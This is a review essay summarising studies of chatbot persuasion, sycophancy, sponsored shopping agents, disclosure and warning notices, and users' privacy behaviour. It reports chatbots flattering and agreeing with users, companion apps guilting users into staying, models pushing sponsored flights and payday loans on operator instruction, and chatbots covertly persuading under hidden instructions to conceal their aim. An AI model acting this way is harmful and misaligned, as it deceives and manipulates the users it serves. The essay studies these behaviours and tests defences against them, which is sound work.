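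The chatbot was also more sycophantic than human advisers, meaning that it was more likely to agree with people and reassure them. It affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. With both kinds of adviser, people who saw more agreement and reassurance tended to think the adviser had tried less to manipulate them. The correlations were −0.41 for the chatbot and −0.40 for humans, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

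Both ratings came from the same person after the same chat, so someone who simply enjoyed the conversation may have answered both questions favourably. The ratings may also have been accurate, because an adviser who endorses your plan isn't moving you away from it, and this chatbot had no instructions to raise or lower donations. The correlation would be more worrying if a chatbot with something to sell made people less suspicious of its recommendations by being agreeable, which this experiment didn't test.

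Greater trust did not lead to different decisions. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. But when the researchers simply asked the model how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

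The researchers think the model adapted to each user's point of view. Whether this counts as loyalty depends on what an adviser is supposed to do. It may serve someone who wants help carrying out her own wishes, but someone who wants to hear a different view could easily mistake the chatbot's agreement for a considered opinion in favour of her plan.

### Whom users blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call chatbot behaviours such as agreement and flattery "dark patterns". The term comes from web design, where it describes pages that mislead or pressure people, for instance by hiding the button that cancels a subscription. The researchers extend it to conversation and include manipulative behaviour that nobody designed on purpose. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply.

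Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed an authority it lacked, seemed to have a commercial agenda or asked intrusive questions. They often overlooked flattery, politeness and wordiness, which seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the tactics they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of these tactics because they found them comforting, convenient or fun. Participants saw two replies together, which probably made manipulation easier to spot than in a person's own chats, where there is only one.

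Some participants blamed the company and its developers, some the model itself and some the user, and they often described the blame as shared or unclear. Facebook users in a study by Eslami and colleagues had similarly blamed themselves for not seeing posts that the feed's filter had hidden. People who blame themselves for being gullible, or the chatbot for being pushy, may never ask whether the company profits from the chatbot's behaviour.

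A model can learn to flatter because people rewarded flattering answers during training, even if nobody at the company wanted this. The operator would still be responsible for correcting the flattery, but a user who concluded that the company had set out to manipulate her would be wrong.

The conflict of interest is easier to see when a user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Roughly two in five replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some made the user feel guilty for going, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

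In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

These users had said what they wanted, so the replies clearly worked against their interests. Keeping people in the chat longer could help an app that measures its success by time spent, but it could also drive subscribers away. A subscription therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator will act in the user's interest, since it may pursue attention even when this reduces its own long-term income. People also seem to recognise this pressure more easily than they recognise a chatbot's tendency to agree with them, perhaps because the pressure interferes with something they are trying to do.

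### Evidence that chatbots can favour the buyer

General-purpose chatbots don't usually behave like salespeople. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched the first replies in 279 older conversations where users had apparently asked for help with a purchase. Sixty-three replies contained a phrase recommending something, 109 contained a qualification such as "it depends", and none contained a phrase meant to close a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Closing phrases were also very rare in newer answers from GPT-5.4, unless the request used a word like "buy" or "book".

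Tannenbaum, who works for a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbot answers, argues that this reluctance to sell can suit a chatbot whose job is to advise the buyer. But the counts measure vocabulary and don't show whether anyone got good advice. They could even mislead, because a chatbot can steer people without using sales phrases. Salvi and colleagues' persuaders worked partly by expressing reservations about rival products, and a search for cautious wording could count those reservations as evidence that the chatbot was serving the buyer.

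Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five invented shopping problems, once in the role of a general assistant and once in the role of a responsible sales representative. It proposed a specific next step in all five cases as a sales representative, but in only two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly chose the right product in three cases. Five cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but advice can still be wrong when it is free of sales pressure.

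Salvi and colleagues' placement group is better evidence that a chatbot can be even-handed. Without instructions to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in practically the same way. However, the operator had told them to use neutral wording, so the result shows that models can follow that instruction, not that they are neutral whatever the operator wants.

Users can also give their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model acted as a travel assistant. The operator's instructions mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines, and the model had to help someone choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar one for $500 to $700.

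Ten openly available models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. The request is about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a user can make it without knowing about the sponsorship.

This is encouraging, but the task was well suited to a table. The two flights were similar and their prices differed by several hundred dollars, so a fair comparison made the better choice obvious. A table would help less with novels, where the important differences don't fit into columns. It also can't reveal a cheaper flight that the operator has kept out of the model's search results. The simulated travellers always sent the request, but a real person has to think of it, and most people in the book experiment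 noticed nothing that would have prompted them to.

In another test, the operator instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans. The user was in financial trouble. The ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier, Sopa and colleagues doubt that comparing prices or knowing more about AI would be enough to protect people in this situation, and think the models' safety training has to address the problem. Someone who urgently needs money may also be less likely to ask for a neutral table.

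### When the assumption is right

When the woman asks ChatGPT whether she has to tell her employer about her epilepsy, OpenAI has no obvious reason to prefer one answer to the other. Its rules keep ads out of the conversation and no product is at stake, so she can reasonably assume that nobody has paid for the answer. ChatGPT could still be wrong or agree with her too readily. If she has already written that she would rather not tell anyone, it would serve her interests by asking whether she drives for work, even though she may not want to hear the question.

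If she asks the same question of an assistant on her company's staff website, the underlying model may be the same, but the operator is now her employer. Her employer writes the assistant's instructions and has its own interest in what she decides. It may have told the assistant to give employees impartial information, or to encourage them to report medical conditions to the personnel department. She can't tell which from the tone of the reply, or from her earlier experience with ChatGPT, which has a different operator.

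With a shop's chatbot or a Sponsored Agent, she should start from the opposite assumption. Such a chatbot can be honest and useful, and may have more information about pill boxes than any general assistant. But the business pays for the chatbot to represent it, so she has little reason to expect the chatbot to mention that a rival's box is cheaper. She can compare prices by asking a chatbot whose provider earns nothing from the sale, or by looking them up herself.

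## Does knowing a chatbot's purpose weaken its influence?

The mistaken-belief explanation holds that people follow biased advice because they think it is impartial. If so, the woman with epilepsy should be harder to sway when the shop first tells her that its chatbot has instructions to sell her a particular pill box. Researchers have tried several notices of this kind, mostly with chatbots that argue about politics. Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do has usually had much more effect than telling them what it is.

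### Knowing that it is an AI

An identity notice tells people only that they are dealing with an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested a written notice in 2024 and reported the results in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

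The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label must therefore have been new information for many people, but it had no detectable effect. However, the AI was labeled an "expert", which may have offset any distrust.

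Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. An OpenAI model tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a human. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, whichever label people had seen. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

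One later experiment, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), did find a difference. A chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in these theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

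Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected the final sample of 554. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people who see through one deception may also be harder to persuade. The researchers also made the chatbot's messages blunter to sound human, and people may have disliked bluntness more from an AI. Ballot and colleagues themselves suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. If they are right, Boissin and colleagues' result may not hold for the woman's questions about her epilepsy drug.

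Labels can also matter more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers typically spread around the average). A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas learning that an AI wrote an argument about student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is.

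### An identity notice and an intent notice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users are told they are dealing with an AI. The article does not prescribe a design for this notice. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisers to label their advertisements as political and name the sponsor, but it does not govern chatbots.

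In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what such a notice does in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each of 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it, in a conversation presented as outreach from a campaign. The researchers took the policies and the chatbot's instructions from a much larger experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), and chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade.

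The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and the researchers varied only what people saw around it:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- Another group saw a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- The remaining group saw the same card with an intent notice added. It began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and explained that it would use facts and expert opinions. It warned that the chatbot had instructions not to reveal its aim. The banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

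Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 with the identity notice, and 6.3 with the intent notice added.

The figures for the control group and the identity notice look alike, but an ordinary statistical test that finds no difference doesn't show that two results are the same, because the study may be too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat the two groups as practically equivalent if the difference was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction. In their statistical model, which allowed for differences between the policies, the estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a margin of error from −1.97 to 2.08. This whole range lies inside the limits, so they could rule out an effect of 3.7 points or more, but not a smaller one.

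Of the people who saw the notice, 97.8% remembered it, so they had not overlooked it. More likely, it told them nothing new. When asked whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of each group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no notice. The chat window and the long, polished, fact-filled replies had probably made it obvious. In the control group, 29.5% even remembered seeing an AI label, although they had not been shown one.

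The mistaken-belief explanation predicts this, because correcting a belief can't change behaviour if hardly anyone holds it. Ballot and colleagues' result is also compatible with this, since they compared an AI with a supposed human, whereas an identity notice on an obvious chatbot doesn't change what people believe. A chatbot that passed for a person might lose some influence if it carried the notice Article 50 requires. People may also want the notice for other reasons, such as deciding whether to talk to the chatbot at all.

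The intent notice made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. They searched harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group (an average of 3.4, compared with 3.0). They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. These reactions resemble the "change of meaning" that Friestad and Wright described in customers who recognise a sales tactic.

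Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the intent notice revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all at once, so nobody can tell which part mattered. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal may itself make people suspicious, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to reveal. A notice that named only the campaign's goal might therefore have less effect.

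### What a warning has to contain

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about LLMs that did not reveal any particular chatbot's instructions. It explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, might select information that favours one side, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot that usually argued against their view.

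Averaged over many comparisons, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this had no detectable additional effect. The general warning lowered attitude change by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so naming the side could still make a modest difference, but it does not seem essential.

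The 48% figure is uncertain because Orchinik and Rand averaged percentage reductions across topics and experiments in which attitudes had moved by very different amounts. When they averaged in points instead, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so neither percentage is exact. Some people's answers would also have drifted towards the middle without any persuasion, so the chatbot did not cause all of the 8.42-point change.

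The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so it seems to have affected mainly how they treated this conversation.

A warning about political bias can also weaken a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. A milder warning reduced it by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than a statement that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction.

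People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, much like the participants who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent notice. But a warning that makes people resist any argument will also make them resist good ones. Here the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the consensus among academic economists, so the warning helped people keep a mistaken belief. Among those who had firmly believed the misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest one.

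Arguing back may also be why warnings work. If so, warnings should have less effect when there is no open argument to resist. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. When a writing assistant suggests how to finish a sentence, the user may be thinking about the wording rather than whether they agree.

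### Why a warning did less for book buyers

In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, by contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%.

| Experiment | What people learned | What the researchers measured | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, identity notice | The chatbot is an AI | Support for a policy | Practically none |
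| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent notice | It is an AI, with its goal, method and instructions | Support for a policy | Reduced by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | LLMs may have motives to persuade and may select information | Political attitudes | Reduced by 48%, or about a quarter when averaged in points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, strongest warning | ChatGPT leans towards the opposing party | Belief in an economic misconception | Reduced by 28% |
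| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, and labels show which | Choice of one book | Reduced by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance |

These results can be compared by the share of the persuasion that each warning removed. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did not argue for them, 26.8% of people chose one, so persuasion added about 34 percentage points. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or about a sixth. Even at the far end of the margin of error, they would have removed only about 12 points, or about a third. The real effect in the bookshop was therefore probably smaller than the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, though it could match the weaker political results.

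The wording may explain some of this. People who saw the political warnings learned how the chatbot might argue, for example by emphasising one side, so they had something to look for in every reply. The book buyers learned only which products the shop was promoting. Someone who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller may not suspect that the chatbot is criticising a rival thriller to help sell the sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues also found that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

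Most participants in the political experiments also already held a view, and the chatbot was usually trying to move them away from it. The book buyers had no earlier choice to defend. If the sponsored thriller matched what they had asked for, they could sensibly pick it even knowing that the shop was promoting it. Little money was at stake in either setting, so the important difference may be whether people feel that they are giving something up.

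The outcomes also differ. A policy rating can show a small drop in support, but a choice between books changes only if the reader comes to prefer another book. Suppose a reader would rate the sponsored thriller 80 out of 100 and the next-best book 60. If a warning lowers the thriller's rating to 70, its lead falls from 20 points to 10, but the reader still chooses it.

None of these experiments gave the same warning in both settings, so it remains untested whether the wording, people's earlier opinions or the type of outcome matters most. Researchers could show book buyers a card like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, with the shop's full instructions, and ask them to rate several books before and after the chat. They could also ask participants in a political experiment to make a choice with consequences. One of Orchinik and Rand's experiments asked which of two organisations should receive a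 $100 donation, but they averaged the answer with those to four attitude questions.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

If announcing a chatbot's purpose weakens its influence, hiding that purpose might make the chatbot especially persuasive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice input and a choice of models, and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it in place of their usual chatbot.

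All participants used the platform for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a chat about jobs or personal finances. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

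The one open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). The researchers estimate that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1.

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to the platform for every group. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had come across the topic at least once.

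A rough correction for this divides the average effect by the share of people who met the topic:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057

This calculation assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on the 40% of people who never saw basic income mentioned. That is plausible, but the instructions might have changed how the chatbot discussed the economy even when it never named the policy. The calculation also leaves out any basic-income arguments that the comparison group came across.

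Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and looked at people who completed the final survey. The hidden instructions raised the share who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divided by about 0.51 instead of 0.60. This estimate also assumes that the instructions affected people only through those conversations and didn't make anyone less likely to have one.

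Either way, lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the people exposed to the topic had moved as much as those in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. It was actually 0.034, so the exposed people moved less than a fifth as far as those in the open conversation.

Much of the remaining difference may come from how little the chatbot said. In a typical conversation where it raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also matter, because people gave their views immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among people whose chats gave an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the corrected estimate was 0.14, though these people had chosen what to talk about and may have differed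 from the rest. More exposure did not clearly increase the effect. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

The comparison shows that a chatbot can persuade people even when it is obviously trying to. People rated the open conversation as much more of an attempt to persuade them than a chat about autumn, by 1.55 standard deviations, but it still changed their minds. The hidden version made people only slightly more suspicious (0.13 standard deviations), but they became a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the two kinds of conversation also differed in length and focus.

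Hidden commercial persuasion may be stronger than this suggests, because shoppers raise the subject themselves, while few people bring up politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If the woman asks which pill box to buy, a sponsored chatbot can start promoting its sponsor's product in its first reply and continue throughout the conversation.

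Hidden persuasion can also work when the conversation stays on the subject. Teng and colleagues asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It defended acts that a participant had judged harshly and criticized acts they had judged mildly. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 9 for the acts it defended, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for those it criticized. Two weeks later, the averages had moved further in the same directions, to 6.8 and 4.7.

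High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, which would look like persuasion in this design. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out, but the scenarios in the comparison condition had started much nearer the middle. Participants rated this chatbot as no more convincing or likeable than a neutral one, so the researchers also infer that the manipulation went unnoticed. But someone could notice an attempt to persuade and still rate both the same. Nobody was warned about the manipulation, so the experiment can't show whether the secrecy mattered.

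### Advisers that are always wrong

Users who receive no notice might still learn from experience to distrust a chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

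| Final question | Did people learn the correct answers along the way? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. When they didn't learn the answers, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Participants had read beforehand that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it would be arguing for a side.

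The rates for questions people felt unsure about partly reflect the study design. Someone who is nearly guessing can easily switch answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have done so by chance in the first experiment. The questions people felt sure about are a stricter test, because the AI always defended a wrong answer and only about 3% of people would have switched by chance.

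Even people who noticed the errors couldn't tell what caused them. In the first experiment, participants gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for how likely it was that the consistently wrong adviser had made honest errors, and 5.9 for how likely it was that it had instructions to mislead them. People can therefore learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable without learning its purpose. If it is biased about only one thing, they may not even learn that it is unreliable. The woman could check a shop chatbot's answers about cleaning pill boxes, find them all accurate, and have no warning that its recommendation favours a sponsor.

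In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, a good record increased the influence of AI advisers much more than that of other participants who played the same role. All the people receiving advice learned the correct answers as they went along. On the final question, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 90% of the time, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

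The result may have more to do with how well the AI argued than with what people believed about it. Greater trust in machines than in humans does not easily explain it, because the participants did not know which kind of adviser they had. Nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly, while about half of those with a human thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The researchers also told the human advisers which answer to defend, and nearly half the time it was not the one they had chosen themselves. Even a person with a perfect record could have explained the answers badly.

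Trust in the AI also started high. In the first conversation of this experiment, before the AI had any record, it changed people's answers 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. After a perfect record, the rate was 90%, which is not a significant increase. In a fairer comparison, where the AI was equally likely to be right in both conversations, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Most people seem to trust a chatbot from the start, and reliable feedback gives them a reason to trust it less.

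### Does telling a chatbot more give it more influence?

Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months has given it information it could use to persuade her. It might choose arguments that suit her, or she might trust it more because it seems to know her. The evidence is mixed on whether personal details make chatbots more persuasive.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises earlier research on whether personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive, which has had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a model with access to people's personal details persuaded them more successfully than human debaters did. But personalisation was ineffective in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with about 77,000 people. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), personalisation looked like the most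 effective strategy when the researchers analysed three experiments afterwards, but it made no significant difference in a fourth, which included a group without personalisation.

Yazan and colleagues ran their own test on an issue people had no earlier opinion about. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should follow its experts and set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. Each participant then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant explained its points through some participants' jobs, studies or hobbies, was warm to others, praising their questions and using emojis, and did both or neither with the rest.

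The plain assistant, with neither feature, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made it about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both it was about as persuasive as the plain version. As in the example of the two thrillers, these differences in confidence did not lead to different decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

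The tailoring in this experiment was conspicuous. The assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background in" nursing, for example, and then added analogies unrelated to flood budgets. The researchers suggest that tailoring and praise may have revealed that the assistant was trying to persuade. If so, personal details could backfire for the same reason that an intent notice works, and a chatbot that used them without announcing it might be more persuasive. The assistant also used the same arguments for everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that choose different arguments for each person.

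Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbots had more freedom. When instructed to persuade, they linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more, though the chatbots may have done it most with readers who were already interested.

None of this tests disclosure that builds up over months. Velez and colleagues came closest. Participants who already used a chatbot gave the new platform a summary their old chatbot had written about them, and everyone then used the platform for weeks before the experiment. The hidden persuasion was still weak, but people in every group supplied these summaries, so we can't tell whether the summaries strengthened it. Repeated conversations with the same adviser don't seem to be enough to increase persuasion. Jones and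 colleagues found no consistent rise over five conversations when people received no feedback, even though the model could refer back to earlier ones.

To test this directly, researchers could let people confide in a chatbot for some time, then randomly decide whether it keeps its notes when it starts making recommendations. The results would need careful interpretation because memory can also improve the advice. If the woman has mentioned that her new drug makes her hands shake, a chatbot that remembers this can suggest a pill box that opens easily. She may be more likely to buy it because the advice is better, even if the shop also earns more from it.

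## Does knowing more about chatbots protect people?

Suppose the woman with epilepsy reads her chatbot's retention rules and learns that HIPAA doesn't cover her chats and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. If she had confided in the chatbot because of mistaken beliefs, she should now reveal fewer things she will later regret sharing, and be harder to sway. But if she had confided because she had nobody else to ask, or because the chatbot's manner was kind, she may reveal just as much.

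Knowing more about chatbots could benefit people by letting them make informed choices. But whether it protects them depends on what they do differently, so researchers have to study informed people's behaviour as well as their opinions.

### Informed people who carry on

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight participants also kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

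Participants who knew a lot about what companies do with chat data were not reliably more concerned or careful than the others. The researchers judged this from interviews, diaries and group discussions rather than a test of knowledge, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate link. They also recruited only people who were already using chatbots for support, so the study would have missed anyone who had learned about the risks and stopped. It may therefore understate how often knowledge changes behaviour.

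Participants who tried to protect their privacy mostly kept confiding in chatbots but changed how they did it. Some used temporary chats or a service that didn't require an account. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because they understood Anthropic's privacy promises at the time to mean that the company would not link one session to another. Now that Claude's memory is on by default, anyone who chose it for this reason has to notice the change and turn memory off.

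Many participants had few alternatives. One could not afford a $200 therapy fee or an online service's lower rate. Another expected companies to use her data whatever she did, and concluded, "let me use it for my advantage". Vecchione and colleagues argue that such people lack options more than information, which is close to the constrained-choice explanation.

One man's account better fits the idea that people's social responses to chatbots are automatic. He had created a romantic partner in a chatbot and knew he was "talking to a robot", but his heart still beat faster when they talked. Knowledge did seem to affect another participant. Learning how companion apps pressure people to stay when they say goodbye had started to push this person away from those apps, perhaps because general-purpose chatbots were an easy substitute.

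### Controls that few people use

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight privacy precautions the researchers listed. The most common was deleting chat history (31.3%), followed by removing sensitive details from messages (27.0%). Only 15 people (7.1%) had opted out of letting a company train models on their chats. Sixty-one knew they could opt out, so most of those who knew had not done so.

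The researchers showed people a mock-up of a chatbot's settings to find out what they thought these controls did. Just over half (54%) correctly said that opting out would stop future training on their data but leave what the model had already learned from it. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

People also expected too much from deletion. Most (76.4%) thought the company would permanently erase a deleted chat immediately, but OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days. More than half expected the model to lose whatever it had learned from the chat, usually at once or within days, although deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it.

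The mock-up didn't belong to a real company, so there was no definite answer about when it would erase a chat. The researchers also explained model training at the start, because some people in a pilot study were unfamiliar with it. Ordinary users may therefore be more confused than the participants were.

It is unclear whether correcting these mistakes would change what people do. Three-quarters of participants had already heard that companies train on chats, and 73.9% were at most slightly concerned about this. People who don't mind training have little reason to opt out, even if they understand the setting. But participants were more concerned about leaks. Training can lead to leaks because a model may memorise a chat and repeat it to someone else, and Malki and colleagues suggest that many people hadn't realised this.

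Some participants were resigned, and one said, "Not using the app doesn't even protect you." Others had tried leaving out personal details but found the answers too generic. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users already considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but that people's behaviour didn't match their concerns.

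Lack of understanding seems to put people off some of the stronger protections. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that people were much less willing to have emotional conversations with a chatbot that had a training opt-out than with one that let them delete chats. They were least willing to use one with local-only processing, which runs on the user's own device. Participants often said they didn't understand these controls. Local processing could keep a diagnosis off the company's servers, so a good explanation might help people accept it. But participants were rating chatbots they hadn't used, and might have chosen differently after trying one.

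### Traits that nobody typed

As the simulated mental health conversations showed, a model can infer traits that users never state. The woman might avoid the word "epilepsy" but mention that she had to stop driving after a blackout and must never miss her evening tablet. The model learned from many texts in which these details appear together, so it could guess her condition.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 American adults could foresee these guesses. ("PII" means personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each person read four short texts that a model had written in the style of online comments. Each text contained clues to one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants first rated how likely a model was to guess each trait. The researchers then revealed the trait and asked them to reword the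 text so that a model could no longer guess it.

On average, people recognised the trait in 48% of the texts, compared with 40% for random guessing. They recognised location and relationship status more than 60% of the time, but occupation only 21% of the time. The researchers found no sign that people who used chatbots more often did better, so experience alone may not teach this skill.

Only 28% of people's rewordings prevented the guess. ChatGPT, given the same task, prevented it for 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to find and replace explicit personal details, did so for at most 24% of the texts in which it found such details.

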